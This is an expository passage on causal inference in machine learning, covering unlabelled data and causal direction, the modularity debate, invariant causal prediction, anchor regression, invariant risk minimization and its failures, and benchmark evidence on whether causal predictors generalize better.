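The information reading also leads to a prediction about ordinary machine learning. In semi-supervised learning, a system has a few labelled examples, such as photographs tagged with the names of the objects in them, and many unlabelled ones. The system needs to learn $P(Y \mid X)$, but the unlabelled examples only show the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, so they can help only if $P(X)$ contains information about $P(Y \mid X)$.

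*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) pointed out that whether unlabelled data helps depends on the direction of causation. If the inputs cause the label, $P(Y \mid X)$ is a mechanism and $P(X)$ should contain no information about it, so unlabelled data should be useless. If the label causes the inputs, the learning problem is anticausal, and unlabelled data may help. Recognizing handwritten digits is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the shape on the page.

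In the sunflower example, someone who wants to predict variety from height can measure a thousand unlabelled plants, see two humps in the distribution of heights, and put the boundary at 150 cm. One labelled plant from each hump is then almost enough to predict variety. Someone who wants to predict height from variety learns nothing from a list of a thousand varieties without heights. *Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* (2014) makes the same connection for the slope test, in which the density of the effect gives information about the function from effect to cause.

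To test the prediction, Schölkopf and colleagues sorted datasets from three earlier studies by causal direction. The clearest comparison was in predicting numbers, where unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven anticausal datasets ($p = 0.0156$, the lowest value the test can give for seven datasets) but usually brought little improvement in the nine causal ones ($p = 0.6523$). In a study of classification with 26 datasets, unlabelled data didn't significantly help in the three causal ones but helped in several of the others.

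The pattern fits the prediction, but the evidence is thin. The researchers sorted the datasets by their own judgement, and the lack of a significant improvement in nine datasets doesn't rule out an improvement. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) found the same pattern in language tasks, using an experiment on deciphering text and a survey of published results. In translation, the causal direction can depend on which text is the original, since the original is a cause of the translation.

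In theory, unlabelled data can reduce errors even when the inputs are causes. A system that can only learn simple functions does best by fitting most closely where inputs are common. Unlabelled data show which inputs are common, although they contain no information about the mechanism. The prediction that unlabelled data do not help therefore applies only to learning $P(Y \mid X)$ itself.

Recent work mostly builds on the prediction instead of testing it again. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) studies how to adapt a model to a new setting with few labels. Its theory covers only anticausal problems, because only in those could unlabelled data from the new setting reveal a changed mechanism. Real tasks often mix the two directions. A doctor diagnosing lung disease might consider both smoking, a cause, and coughing, an effect. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional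 Cluster Assumption* (2019) addresses such mixtures. *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* (Moore, Shim and colleagues, 2025) allows more general causal graphs. It fits a causal model with the help of unlabelled data, uses the model to generate extra labelled examples, and reports better predictions on simulated and real data.

### The dispute over modularity

Philosophers have mostly argued about the influence reading, which they call modularity. Nancy Cartwright denies that causal systems generally have this property. Her example is a carburettor, the part of an older petrol engine that mixes fuel with air. The amount of petrol in its chamber depends on how much a pump delivers and how much comes out of a tube. Both relations depend on the shape of the chamber, because engineers save space and material by making one part do several jobs. Reshaping the chamber to alter one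 relation therefore alters the other. Since the carburettor is still a causal system, Cartwright concludes that modularity can't be part of what causation is.

Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defended modularity in a 1999 article, *Independence, Invariance and the Causal Markov Condition*. In their version, each equation in a correct causal model should still hold when someone intervenes to set the value of a variable that another equation determines. They argue that this requirement is closely connected to the idea of a cause as something we could use to change its effect. If setting $X$ always changed the rule by which $Y$ responds to $X$, it would be hard to say what effect $X$ has on $Y$. On their view, equations represent distinct mechanisms only if it is possible to disrupt each one separately.

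A defender could say that reshaping the chamber isn't an intervention of the required kind. A mechanic might instead use a syringe to fix the amount of petrol from the pump, which would leave the rule for the tube unchanged. On this view, the chamber's shape is another variable that affects both flows, and once the model includes it, both equations remain true when the shape changes. Cartwright replies to arguments of this type that nothing guarantees a sufficiently narrow intervention for every variable.

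The defence works for a model that includes everything the mechanisms share, but it is less helpful to someone analysing data. If nobody measured the shape of the chamber, a new design would look like two mechanisms changing at once. Machine learning relies on the principle for such unplanned changes, where no one has chosen an intervention that affects only one variable.

### Feedback, design and natural selection

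Feedback can make one mechanism respond to a change in another. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that this undermined the models governments used to plan their policies. If a central bank allows more inflation in order to reduce unemployment, workers come to expect inflation and demand higher wages, so the old relation between inflation and unemployment no longer holds. Lucas's remedy, in the spirit of Frisch, was to look for more autonomous relations, such as people's preferences, from which economists could derive people's response to a new policy.

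Loops can also be unrolled in time, so that this year's foxes affect next year's rabbits, which affect the foxes of the year after. This removes the loop but creates a problem for the information reading, because the mechanism is the same every year, so learning it once reveals all the later copies. Janzing and Schölkopf admit that independence "fails spectacularly" for such series when their distribution is constant over time.

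The principle still applies if a series has a definite beginning. Suppose a particle starts at position $z$ and at each step moves right with probability $q$ and otherwise left. The starting point depends only on $z$, and the rule for moving depends only on $q$. In reverse, the process starts from a distribution that depends on both $z$ and $q$, and follows a rule that moves the particle towards $z$. The reversed process's starting distribution and rule therefore both depend on $z$, and this shared dependence reveals the true direction of time.

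Natural selection and design are harder cases, since both adjust mechanisms to their inputs. In 1981 the biologist Simon Laughlin compared the response of certain nerve cells in a fly's eye with the contrasts in natural scenes. The response curve closely followed the cumulative distribution of the contrasts, so it was steepest for the most common ones. This is efficient because it uses all levels of response about equally often, but it violates the assumption of the slope test. If $f$ is exactly the cumulative distribution of $X$, its slope equals the density of $X$, and $Y = f(X)$ is uniform. The slope test would then give the wrong causal direction, from the nerve cell's response to the contrast in the scene.

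Janzing and Schölkopf would treat the match as evidence of a further causal link. If two machines print the same long string, one engineer probably designed both. Similarly, the contrasts that flies encountered over millions of years are a cause of how their eyes work now. This reply preserves the principle by extending the system to include its history, which a dataset about present-day flies doesn't contain. The influence reading can hold without that extension, since showing a fly an unusual scene for a few seconds doesn't change the structure of its eye.

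*Causality in the human niche* argues that the information reading is often unhelpful even where it is true. Similar things tend to work in similar ways, so what someone learns about one dog or one door is useful for the next. A learner that assumed every mechanism to be unrelated to the others would waste this knowledge. Janzing and Schölkopf partially answer this objection by treating dependence as relative to background knowledge. For example, any two human genomes are very similar, but similarity beyond what all human genomes share suggests that two people are more closely related. Mechanisms could likewise be independent given what others of their kind have in common, although the learner must then decide which similarities belong to the background.

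### The choice of variables

The principle can hold for one set of variables and fail for another that describes the same system. In Arntzenius's example, $A$ and $B$ are independent, and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose that something changes only the mechanism of $A$, so that $A = 1$ with probability 90%. If we describe the system by $A$ and $B$, only the factor $P(A)$ changes. If we describe it by $D = A + B$ and $E = A - B$, both $P(D)$ and $P(E \mid D)$ change. The probability that $D = 2$ rises from 25% to 45%, and the probability that $E = 2$ given $D = 0$ rises from 50% to 90%.

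Badly chosen variables can make the effect of an intervention undefined. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used the example of total cholesterol, which is roughly the sum of a type that promotes heart disease (LDL) and one traditionally thought to protect against it (HDL). Raising the total by a given amount could increase or reduce the risk, depending on which type goes up, so no single mechanism $P(\text{disease} \mid \text{total cholesterol})$ holds for every way of changing the total.

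For this reason, Schölkopf and colleagues suggest that a causal model should include a list of the interventions it allows, and that the right variables depend on the task and on what people can change. Doctors who have a drug that affects only LDL, for example, need a model with LDL as a variable. This makes the principle more like a standard for choosing a description than a law of nature. By that standard, good variables are those whose mechanisms change separately.

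This standard could become circular. If researchers select variables because the mechanisms changed separately in their data, the same data can't also confirm the principle. But they can still test whether the next change from a new source also leaves most of the mechanisms unaffected, as their choice of variables implies.

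## Why stable mechanisms should make predictions robust

If most mechanisms survive the next change, a predictor built on a surviving mechanism should go on working. This is the usual argument for causal structure in machine learning, and it has four premises:

1. Every distribution shift is a change in one or more mechanisms.
2. Usually only a few mechanisms change at once.
3. The mechanism that produces the target $Y$ is not one of them.
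4. The predictor has access to all the direct causes of $Y$.

If these conditions hold, $P(Y \mid \text{causes of } Y)$ stays the same after a shift, so a causal predictor, which uses only the causes of its target, needs no retraining.

The first premise follows directly from the causal factorization. The other three are claims about the world, and any of them can be false.

### A worked example

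Suppose a clinic predicts the severity of a lung disease, $Y$, from how much a patient smokes, $X_1$, and how much the patient coughs, $X_2$. Smoking is a cause of the disease. Coughing is an effect of it, which makes $X_2$ an anticausal feature. With every quantity measured from its average,

$$Y := X_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad X_2 := aY + e$$

where $X_1$, $\varepsilon$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The number $a$ is how strongly the disease makes people cough. It is 1 in the training data, and a cough medicine would lower it.

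The causal predictor is simply $X_1$. It misses by $\varepsilon$, so its mean squared error is 1 whatever happens to $a$. Ordinary regression on both inputs gives $(X_1 + X_2)/2$, which misses by

$$\frac{1-a}{2}X_1 + \frac{2-a}{2}\varepsilon - \frac{1}{2}e$$

Squaring the three coefficients and adding them gives a mean squared error of $0.5a^2 - 1.5a + 1.5$. In training this is 0.5, half the error of the causal predictor. A mild medicine that lowers $a$ to 0.8 raises the error only to 0.62. The two predictors have equal error near $a = 0.38$. If doctors gave the sickest patients so much medicine that they coughed less than everyone else, $a$ could fall to −1, and the error would be 3.5.

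The causal predictor protects against large shifts in $a$, but it is less accurate than the regression when $a$ stays near 1. If $a$ has mean 1 and variance $v$ across future clinics, the regression has an average error of $0.5 + 0.5v$, so the causal predictor is better on average only if $v$ is above 1. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general result of this type. If the coefficient that links $Y$ to its effect varies around zero, regression on pooled data never has the lower average error. If the coefficient varies around some other value, the pooled regression has the higher average error once the variance is large enough.

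The comparison also depends on which mechanism changes:

| Change after training | Error of $X_1$ | Error of $(X_1 + X_2)/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| Smoking varies more (variance of $X_1$ rises to 4) | 1 | 0.5 |
| A pollutant adds 2 to everyone's severity | 5 | 1.5 |
| Coughing: $a$ falls to 0.8 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Coughing: $a$ falls to −1 | 1 | 3.5 |

Only a large change in the mechanism for coughing favours the causal predictor. A change in smoking habits harms neither predictor. When the pollutant changes the mechanism of $Y$ itself, the regression does much better, because patients' coughs reflect the extra disease and their smoking doesn't. The case for causal predictors therefore depends on expecting that the mechanisms of effects will change a lot and the mechanism of the target won't.

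### Sparse mechanism shift

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis holds that few mechanisms change at once. In the version of Schölkopf and colleagues, small changes in a distribution tend to show up in only some factors of the causal factorization. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) note in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* that learning is impossible if the changes between environments can be arbitrary, so some restriction of this kind is necessary.

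Sparsity makes it more likely, but not certain, that the target's mechanism stays the same. If one of 20 mechanisms changes, and each is equally likely to be the one, the target's mechanism has a 95% chance of staying the same. If ten change, the chance is only 50%. There is also some tension between the hypothesis and how people use it, because the hypothesis is about small changes in the data, while the causal predictor is useful under large ones.

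The hypothesis can also be used to find the causal graph. Perry and colleagues propose a score based on how many mechanisms change between environments, and they prove that it identifies the whole graph with high probability if shifts are sparse. The clinic example shows why this can work. Data from one environment cannot distinguish the true chain $X_1 \rightarrow Y \rightarrow X_2$ from its reversal or from the fork $X_1 \leftarrow Y \rightarrow X_2$, because the three are Markov equivalent. If we add one environment in which $a$ changes and another in which the variance of $X_1$ changes, each alters one factor of the true chain relative to the original data. That makes two changes in total for the true chain, compared with three for the fork and five for the reversed chain.

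In the first of these environments, only a mechanism that links a cause to its effect changes, and in the second, only the distribution of a cause changes. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) treats both as forms of sparse mechanism shift.

### The minimax theorem

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues give the argument for robustness an exact form. Let $S^*$ be a set of inputs for which $P(Y \mid X_{S^*})$ is the same in every environment, including the one where people will use the predictor. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the family of all distributions that share this conditional distribution (subject to a technical condition on their densities). Then the predictor $f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{S^*} = x_{S^*}]$ has the lowest possible worst-case error:

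$$f^* \in \arg\min_{f}\; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_P\left[(Y - f(X))^2\right]$$

If nobody intervenes on $Y$, its direct causes form such a set. The causal predictor then minimizes the maximum error under arbitrary interventions on the inputs, a property called "minimax".

The clinic example shows the idea of the proof. At $a = 0$, coughing has nothing to do with the disease, so no predictor can have an error below 1. Every predictor therefore has a worst-case error of at least 1, and the causal predictor's error never exceeds 1. In general, the family $\mathcal{P}$ contains distributions in which the remaining inputs are pure noise, where relying on them can increase a predictor's error but not reduce it.

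The argument holds even without enormous shifts. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, proved that the causal function is minimax if the possible interventions include at least one that makes the inputs independent of the hidden influences on $Y$. In the clinic example, this condition is met if $a$ could be 0.

If we can rule that out, other predictors give better guarantees. Suppose $a$ will stay between 0.5 and 1.5. The predictor $0.8X_1 + 0.4X_2$ then has an error of at most 0.8. No predictor has a lower worst-case error over this range, because 0.8 is the lowest error possible at $a = 0.5$. But if the range is wrong, the error is 1.2 at $a = 0$ and 2.48 at $a = -1$. Christiansen and colleagues show that, in general, a predictor that is minimax for one set of interventions can do worse than the causal function under another.

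The learner must also know the causal function wherever the new inputs lie. If nobody in the training data smokes more than 20 cigarettes a day, a flexible model has no basis for a prediction at 60. Christiansen and colleagues show that generalizing beyond the training range requires an assumption about the function's shape, and their method, NILE, assumes that it continues as a straight line. The invariance must also extend to the new environment. Researchers can test it across the training environments, but Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that training data cannot be used to test it in an unseen one. They believe that no interesting guarantee is possible without an assumption of this type.

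### Missing causes and hidden confounding

A missing cause of $Y$ is harmless if it is independent of the measured inputs and its distribution stays the same, because it is then part of the noise $\varepsilon$. If its distribution changes, as with the pollutant, $P(Y \mid X_1)$ changes too. The problem is worse if the missing cause also affects an input.

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give an example with one input $X$ and a hidden variable $H$:

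$$X := A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y := X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$$

$A$ marks which of two groups an observation comes from and is 1 or −1 with equal probability. $H$ and the noise terms have variance 1. Raising $X$ by one unit raises $Y$ by one unit, so the causal coefficient is 1. But regressing $Y$ on $X$ gives a coefficient of 1.67, because a high $X$ is evidence of a high $H$. Although the predictor's only input is a cause of $Y$, $P(Y \mid X)$ isn't a mechanism, because the mechanism also has $H$ as an input.

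Knowing the true coefficient would only sometimes help. If someone sets the group's contribution to $X$ to a fixed value $t$, the causal coefficient has an error of 5 for every $t$. The regression has an error of $3.22 + 0.44t^2$, which is lower until $t$ reaches 2. If the average of $H$ shifts by $t$ instead, the errors are $5 + 4t^2$ for the causal coefficient and $3.67 + 1.78t^2$ for the regression, so the causal coefficient is worse for every $t$. This is because the causal coefficient is the right one for interventions on $X$, and a shift in $H$ is not an intervention on $X$.

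Christiansen and colleagues also construct models that agree exactly on the training data but differ in how strongly the hidden variable affects $Y$ once an intervention makes the input a multiple of that variable. They prove that no method can find a predictor that is close to minimax for all of these models, and that any coefficient other than the causal one can be arbitrarily far from the best.

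### Invariant causal prediction

So far the causes of $Y$ were known. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the argument round to find them. If the causes of $Y$ predict it in the same way everywhere, then a set of inputs whose predictions vary between environments can't be the full set of causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

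1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, regress $Y$ on that subset and test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Report only the variables that belong to every subset kept.

Suppose a second clinic has $a = 0.5$ and a variance of 4 for $X_1$. With unlimited data, the regressions would give:

| Inputs | Coefficients, clinic 1 | Error | Coefficients, clinic 2 | Error | Result |
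|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 | – | 5 | reject |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | keep |
| $X_2$ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 2.22 | reject |
| $X_1, X_2$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.8 | reject |

Only smoking passes, so the method correctly reports smoking. If the clinics differed only in $a$, severity would have the same distribution in both, and the empty set would also pass. The method would then report nothing, because the empty set contains no variables.

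This caution is meant to limit false causes. If each test wrongly rejects a true invariance at most 5% of the time, the reported set contains no false causes with probability at least 95%. This is because the set of true causes passes its own test with at least that probability, and when it does, step 3 can't report anything outside it. The method doesn't require knowing which variables changed between the environments, provided that the mechanism of $Y$ didn't. With a single environment the answer is always empty, apart from testing errors, and in principle more environments can only add to what the method can identify. The main practical limit is that the number of subsets doubles with each input, so thirty inputs give more than a billion subsets.

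A method that finds causes may predict poorly. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues run similar tests, but from the subsets that pass, they choose the one with the smallest error on held-out data. When all environments are alike, their method uses every input, while invariant causal prediction uses none. But their method gives less protection against changes that the training environments don't include. If the training clinics differed only in how much smoking varied, both $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ would pass. Invariant causal prediction would report only smoking, while their method would choose both inputs, so its predictions could fail if a new cough medicine came into use.

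### Anchor regression

Choosing a subset is an all-or-nothing decision about each input. Anchor regression, the method of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, lets the user decide how much insurance to buy. It requires an "anchor" $A$, a variable such as the clinic or the year that no other variable in the system affects. Write $P_A(Z)$ for the part of $Z$ that a linear regression on $A$ can predict. The method then splits the prediction error into a part that varies with the anchor and a part that doesn't, and weights the former by $\gamma$:

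$$b^{\gamma} = \arg\min_b\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R_b - P_A(R_b)\right)^2\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[P_A(R_b)^2\right], \qquad R_b = Y - X^{\top}b$$

At $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary regression, and at $\gamma = 0$ it is regression after adjusting for the anchor. As $\gamma$ grows, the method more heavily penalizes errors that vary with the anchor. In the limit, it gives the causal coefficient if $A$ is a valid instrument, meaning that $A$ affects $Y$ only through the inputs and is unrelated to the hidden causes.

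To see the dial at work, let $a$ stay at 1 and let the air at two clinics differ, so that $X_2 := Y + A + e$ with $A = 1$ at the dry clinic and $A = -1$ at the humid one. The solution puts a weight of $1/(2+\gamma)$ on coughing and the rest on smoking. These are its errors at a new clinic whose air shifts coughing by 0, 2, 3 or 5:

| $\gamma$ | Weight on coughing | Shift 0 | Shift 2 | Shift 3 | Shift 5 |
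|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 6.75 |
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.27 |
| ∞ (causal) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that, in linear models, the quantity being minimized equals the worst-case error over all shifts of size up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ in the directions the anchor moved the data. So $\gamma = 5$ is the best choice for protecting against shifts of up to about 2.24.

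The theorem doesn't require the anchor to be a valid instrument, so the anchor may affect $Y$ directly or affect hidden variables. In that case the method can't recover the causal coefficient, but its guarantee still holds for shifts like those the anchor produced. In the example with the hidden variable $H$, $\gamma = 5$ gives a coefficient of 1.29. If the input's shift is $t = 1.8$, this coefficient's error is 4.28, compared with 4.66 for ordinary regression and 5 for the causal coefficient. The method protects only against shifts in the directions in which the anchor varied, so training on clinics that differ only in humidity wouldn't protect against a shift in smoking.

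### Invariant risk minimization

These methods all start from meaningful inputs. No subset of pixels contains the causes of the label "cow", so testing subsets of pixels is pointless. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed learning the variables and the invariance together. A network computes a representation $\Phi$ of the input, and a classifier $w$ turns it into a prediction. Writing $R_k$ for the average loss in environment $k$, the objective (IRM for short) is

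$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_k R_k(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R_k(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } k$$

The representation must allow one classifier to be the best possible in every environment. If a network represents the grass in cow pictures, and grass is a better clue in one country than in another, the best classifier differs between the two countries, so the representation fails the condition.

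This is hard to compute, because checking the condition means solving a separate training problem for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier to multiplication by $w = 1$ and penalizes any environment in which a slightly different multiplier would reduce the loss:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_k \left[ R_k(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_k(w\,\Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

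The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the clinic example, take $\Phi = (X_1 + X_2)/2$. The best multiplier is 1 where $a = 1$ and about 1.14 where $a = 0.5$, so the penalty is positive. For $\Phi = X_1$, the best multiplier is 1 in both places, so the penalty is zero.

Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated IRM on coloured images of handwritten digits. The task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. A network trained in the ordinary way learned to rely on colour and scored 17.1% on the test. One trained with IRM scored 66.9%, close to the 73.0% of a network given only grey images.

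They also question how often ordinary training needs this help. When people label photographs, the picture causes the label, because the annotator looks at the picture to choose it. $P(\text{label} \mid \text{pixels})$ should therefore be stable, and ordinary training should succeed given enough varied data. The problem is more serious when the label comes from elsewhere, as when a biopsy supplies the label for an X-ray.

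### How invariant risk minimization fails

A predictor can look invariant without being causal. Suppose two clinics have $a = 1$ and $a = 0.5$ and are otherwise the same. Regressing severity on coughing alone gives a coefficient of 2/3 in both, so coughing satisfies the IRM condition exactly. Its average error over the two clinics is 1, the same as that of smoking, but at $a = -1$ its error is 6. Invariant causal prediction would reject coughing because the spread of its errors differs between the two clinics. Adding a third clinic with $a = 0.8$ would also violate the IRM condition, since the coefficient there is 0.70.

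A learner with many features doesn't need such luck. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a classification problem with some invariant features and $d_e$ others whose relation to the label varies, assuming unlimited data from each environment. When the observations are a linear mixture of the features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more than $d_e$ environments, apart from degenerate cases. With $d_e$ or fewer, the best solution of the IRM objective relies on the varying features, because the learner has enough free weights to combine them into one feature whose optimal coefficient is the same in every training environment. With a hundred varying features, IRM would thus need 101 environments. The original theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues required even more, about $d - r + d/r$ environments for $d$ inputs and a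 representation of rank $r$.

When the mixture is nonlinear, extra environments may not help unless they nearly cover the range of possible environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that keeps only the invariant features for inputs close to the training data and uses all features everywhere else. It matches the ideal predictor on all but an exponentially small fraction of the training examples, so its penalty is tiny. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on nearly every input, and if the correlations are reversed, it can be wrong about 97.5% of the time. This proves that bad solutions exist and score well, but not that training a real network would find them.

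The practical version, IRMv1, also has a flaw, because it approximates IRM restricted to a linear classifier, which can do worse than ordinary training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows this with the coloured digits reduced to two yes-or-no inputs, shape and colour. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test. The ideal version of IRM uses only shape and has a test loss of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the linear version.

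The restricted version does worse because a multiplier can only detect errors that don't cancel. In the first training environment, with labels coded as 1 and −1, the learned predictor outputs 0.956 when shape and colour both point to 1, but the true average label is 0.946. When shape points to 1 and colour to −1, it outputs 0.294 instead of 0.385. It is overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second, so no rescaling improves it. Kamath and colleagues prove that even infinitely many training environments may not fix this. They also show that the ideal version can choose the worse of two truly invariant predictors, and that finite samples add to the problem because a representation that is invariant in the population rarely looks exactly invariant in the data.

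### Proposed repairs

In an early proposal from 2020, David Krueger and colleagues penalized differences in the loss itself between environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their negative results also apply to this penalty and several similar ones. Krueger's penalty would also count against the causal predictor at the clinic if $\varepsilon$ merely varied more in one town than in another.

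IRM requires the average label at each value of the representation to be the same across environments. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reverses this condition and requires the average representation at each value of the label to be the same. In one artificial regression problem, the reversed condition gave a test error of 0.46, the same as a model given the correct features, while the better version of IRM gave 0.62. But the reversed condition can reject a genuine cause. If the variance of smoking rises from 1 to 4, the average amount of smoking among patients with severity $y$ goes from $0.5y$ to $0.8y$, although smoking affects the disease as before. Arjovsky and colleagues had made the same objection to related methods that match features within each label.

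*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) keeps the original direction and strengthens the check. It trains a predictor against an adversary that searches for systematic errors in each environment, instead of testing only a single multiplier. This would expose a mistake like the one in the two-input example, because the adversary can test each combination of shape and colour separately. Under the conditions of the accompanying theorem, the method's target is the largest set of inputs whose predictions carry over to a new environment, provided that only the variables covered by the theorem's intervention condition change there. The method selects among measured inputs, though, so for photographs someone would still have to supply the variables.

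## Do causal predictors hold up better when the data change?

Surveys and hospital records, unlike photographs, come with variables already defined, so a researcher can pick out the likely causes of a target by hand, train a predictor on those alone and test it in a new setting. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) ran this test on 16 prediction tasks. On every task, the predictors that used only causes did no better than those that used every feature.

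### The sixteen tasks

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. Each task has a training domain and a test domain. The income task, for example, is to predict who earns at least $56,000. Its test data come from New England and its training data from the rest of the United States.

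Nastl and Hardt sorted each dataset's features using published research and, for the intensive care data, help from a medical practitioner. They called a feature "causal" only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A wider set, "arguably causal", adds features that plausibly affect the target, including some that the target also affects. Five tasks also have "anticausal" features, which are almost certainly effects of the target.

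For each set of features, they trained up to 23 kinds of model, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and invariant risk minimization (IRM). They tried 50 settings of each and kept the most accurate on held-out data from the training domain. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

Using all the features gave the highest accuracy, to within the error bars, in both domains of all 16 tasks. The arguably causal features did at least as well as the strictly causal ones in every case. The table below describes four of the tasks, with approximate accuracies read from Nastl and Hardt's charts. Each range covers the best models for all three feature sets and a constant guess.

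| Task | Test domain | Features: all / arguably causal / causal | Accuracy in training domain | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Respondents who aren't white | 25 / 17 / 4 | 87–88% | 82.5–83.5% |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 / 21 / 11 | 96.5–97.5% | 95–96% |
| Income | New England | 23 / 15 / 4 | 70–80% | 60–80% |
| Death in hospital | Medicare patients | 7,491 / 1,445 / 5 | 90–96% | 87–89% |

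For diabetes and unemployment, the choice of features changes accuracy by only about a point. It can matter much more for income.

Causal predictors also generally failed to hold their accuracy better between domains. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less with all the features than with only the causal ones. The causal features had the smaller drop only in predicting death in hospital, where the model simply gave the most common answer. A predictor that does this can be very stable but useless, and causal predictors did little more in seven of the 16 tasks.

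### What happened with diabetes

The diabetes data come from a health survey with 1.4 million respondents. Nastl and Hardt counted four features as causal: education, sex, marital status and having smoked at least 100 cigarettes. They included marital status because marital stress appears to raise the risk of diabetes. Obesity is only arguably causal, since insulin treatment can make people gain weight. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, strokes and heart disease count as effects, and so does health insurance, because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured.

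These four causes are a weak basis for a diagnosis. The theory requires the selected features to include all the direct causes, but no selection from the 25 features could have done so, because age and family history are not among them.

The drop in accuracy also seems to have little to do with misleading features. Gardner and colleagues found that a well-tuned boosted-tree model lost 4.5 points of accuracy in the test groups. A model that predicts "no diabetes" for everyone loses 4.7 points, because diabetes is more common in those groups. Dropping blood pressure from the inputs wouldn't prevent a loss of this kind. Across TableShift, accuracy in the training domain and the change in how common each answer is together explain 99% of the variation in test accuracy.

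### Adding effects helped

Most surprisingly, adding the anticausal features to the causal features improved test accuracy in all five tasks, even though the anticausal features did poorly on their own. Alone, they were no better than a constant guess in the training domain, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the test domain.

A likely reason is that effects carry information about unrecorded causes, as coughs did when a pollutant made the clinic's patients sicker. For instance, high blood pressure is more common in older people, so it can partly substitute for age when age is missing from the data.

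Methods designed to find invariant relationships didn't do better than selecting features by hand. Eight tasks had enough training domains for IRM and four related methods, and none of the five beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Causal discovery methods often returned no causes. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in one of six tasks, the PC algorithm in four of 14, and FCI in one of 14. For diabetes, PC and FCI both returned only high blood pressure, which Nastl and Hardt list as an effect. A newer algorithm, which they ran on a sample of 1,000 people, gave being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

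Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. Subsets significantly outperformed the full set in only one task, ASSISTments. The task is to predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly in an online learning tool, and the training and test data come from different schools. A boosted-tree model lost 34.5 points on this task, compared with 13.2 for a constant guess, so something the model had learned was misleading. All the better subsets left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, even though that skill is one of the clearest causes of a right or wrong answer in the study. Nastl and Hardt don't explain this result. The mix of skills differs a lot between the two groups of schools, so the model may have had too few examples of some skills to learn their effect.

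### Similar results with images

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had already reported a similar result for images. Researchers had proposed many algorithms for "domain generalization", or predicting well in an environment absent from training, but had tested them under inconsistent conditions. The paper introduced a common test, DomainBed, with seven image datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing the final model. When implemented carefully, ordinary training, which pools the data from all training environments and minimizes the average error, matched the state of the art across the datasets.

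Results from later benchmarks are mostly similar. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation. It also reports that in WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets including satellite images and tissue samples, large drops in performance remain even for methods that do well on synthetic tasks. In TableShift, none of the 19 methods tested consistently beat the standard ones. Some robustness methods reduced the drop between domains but also lowered accuracy in the training domain.

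Ordinary training may owe some of its performance to pretraining. Image models usually start from a network already trained to classify a large set of labelled photographs, and those photographs may contain information about the test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends starting from scratch or from a network trained without labels, and using several test domains.

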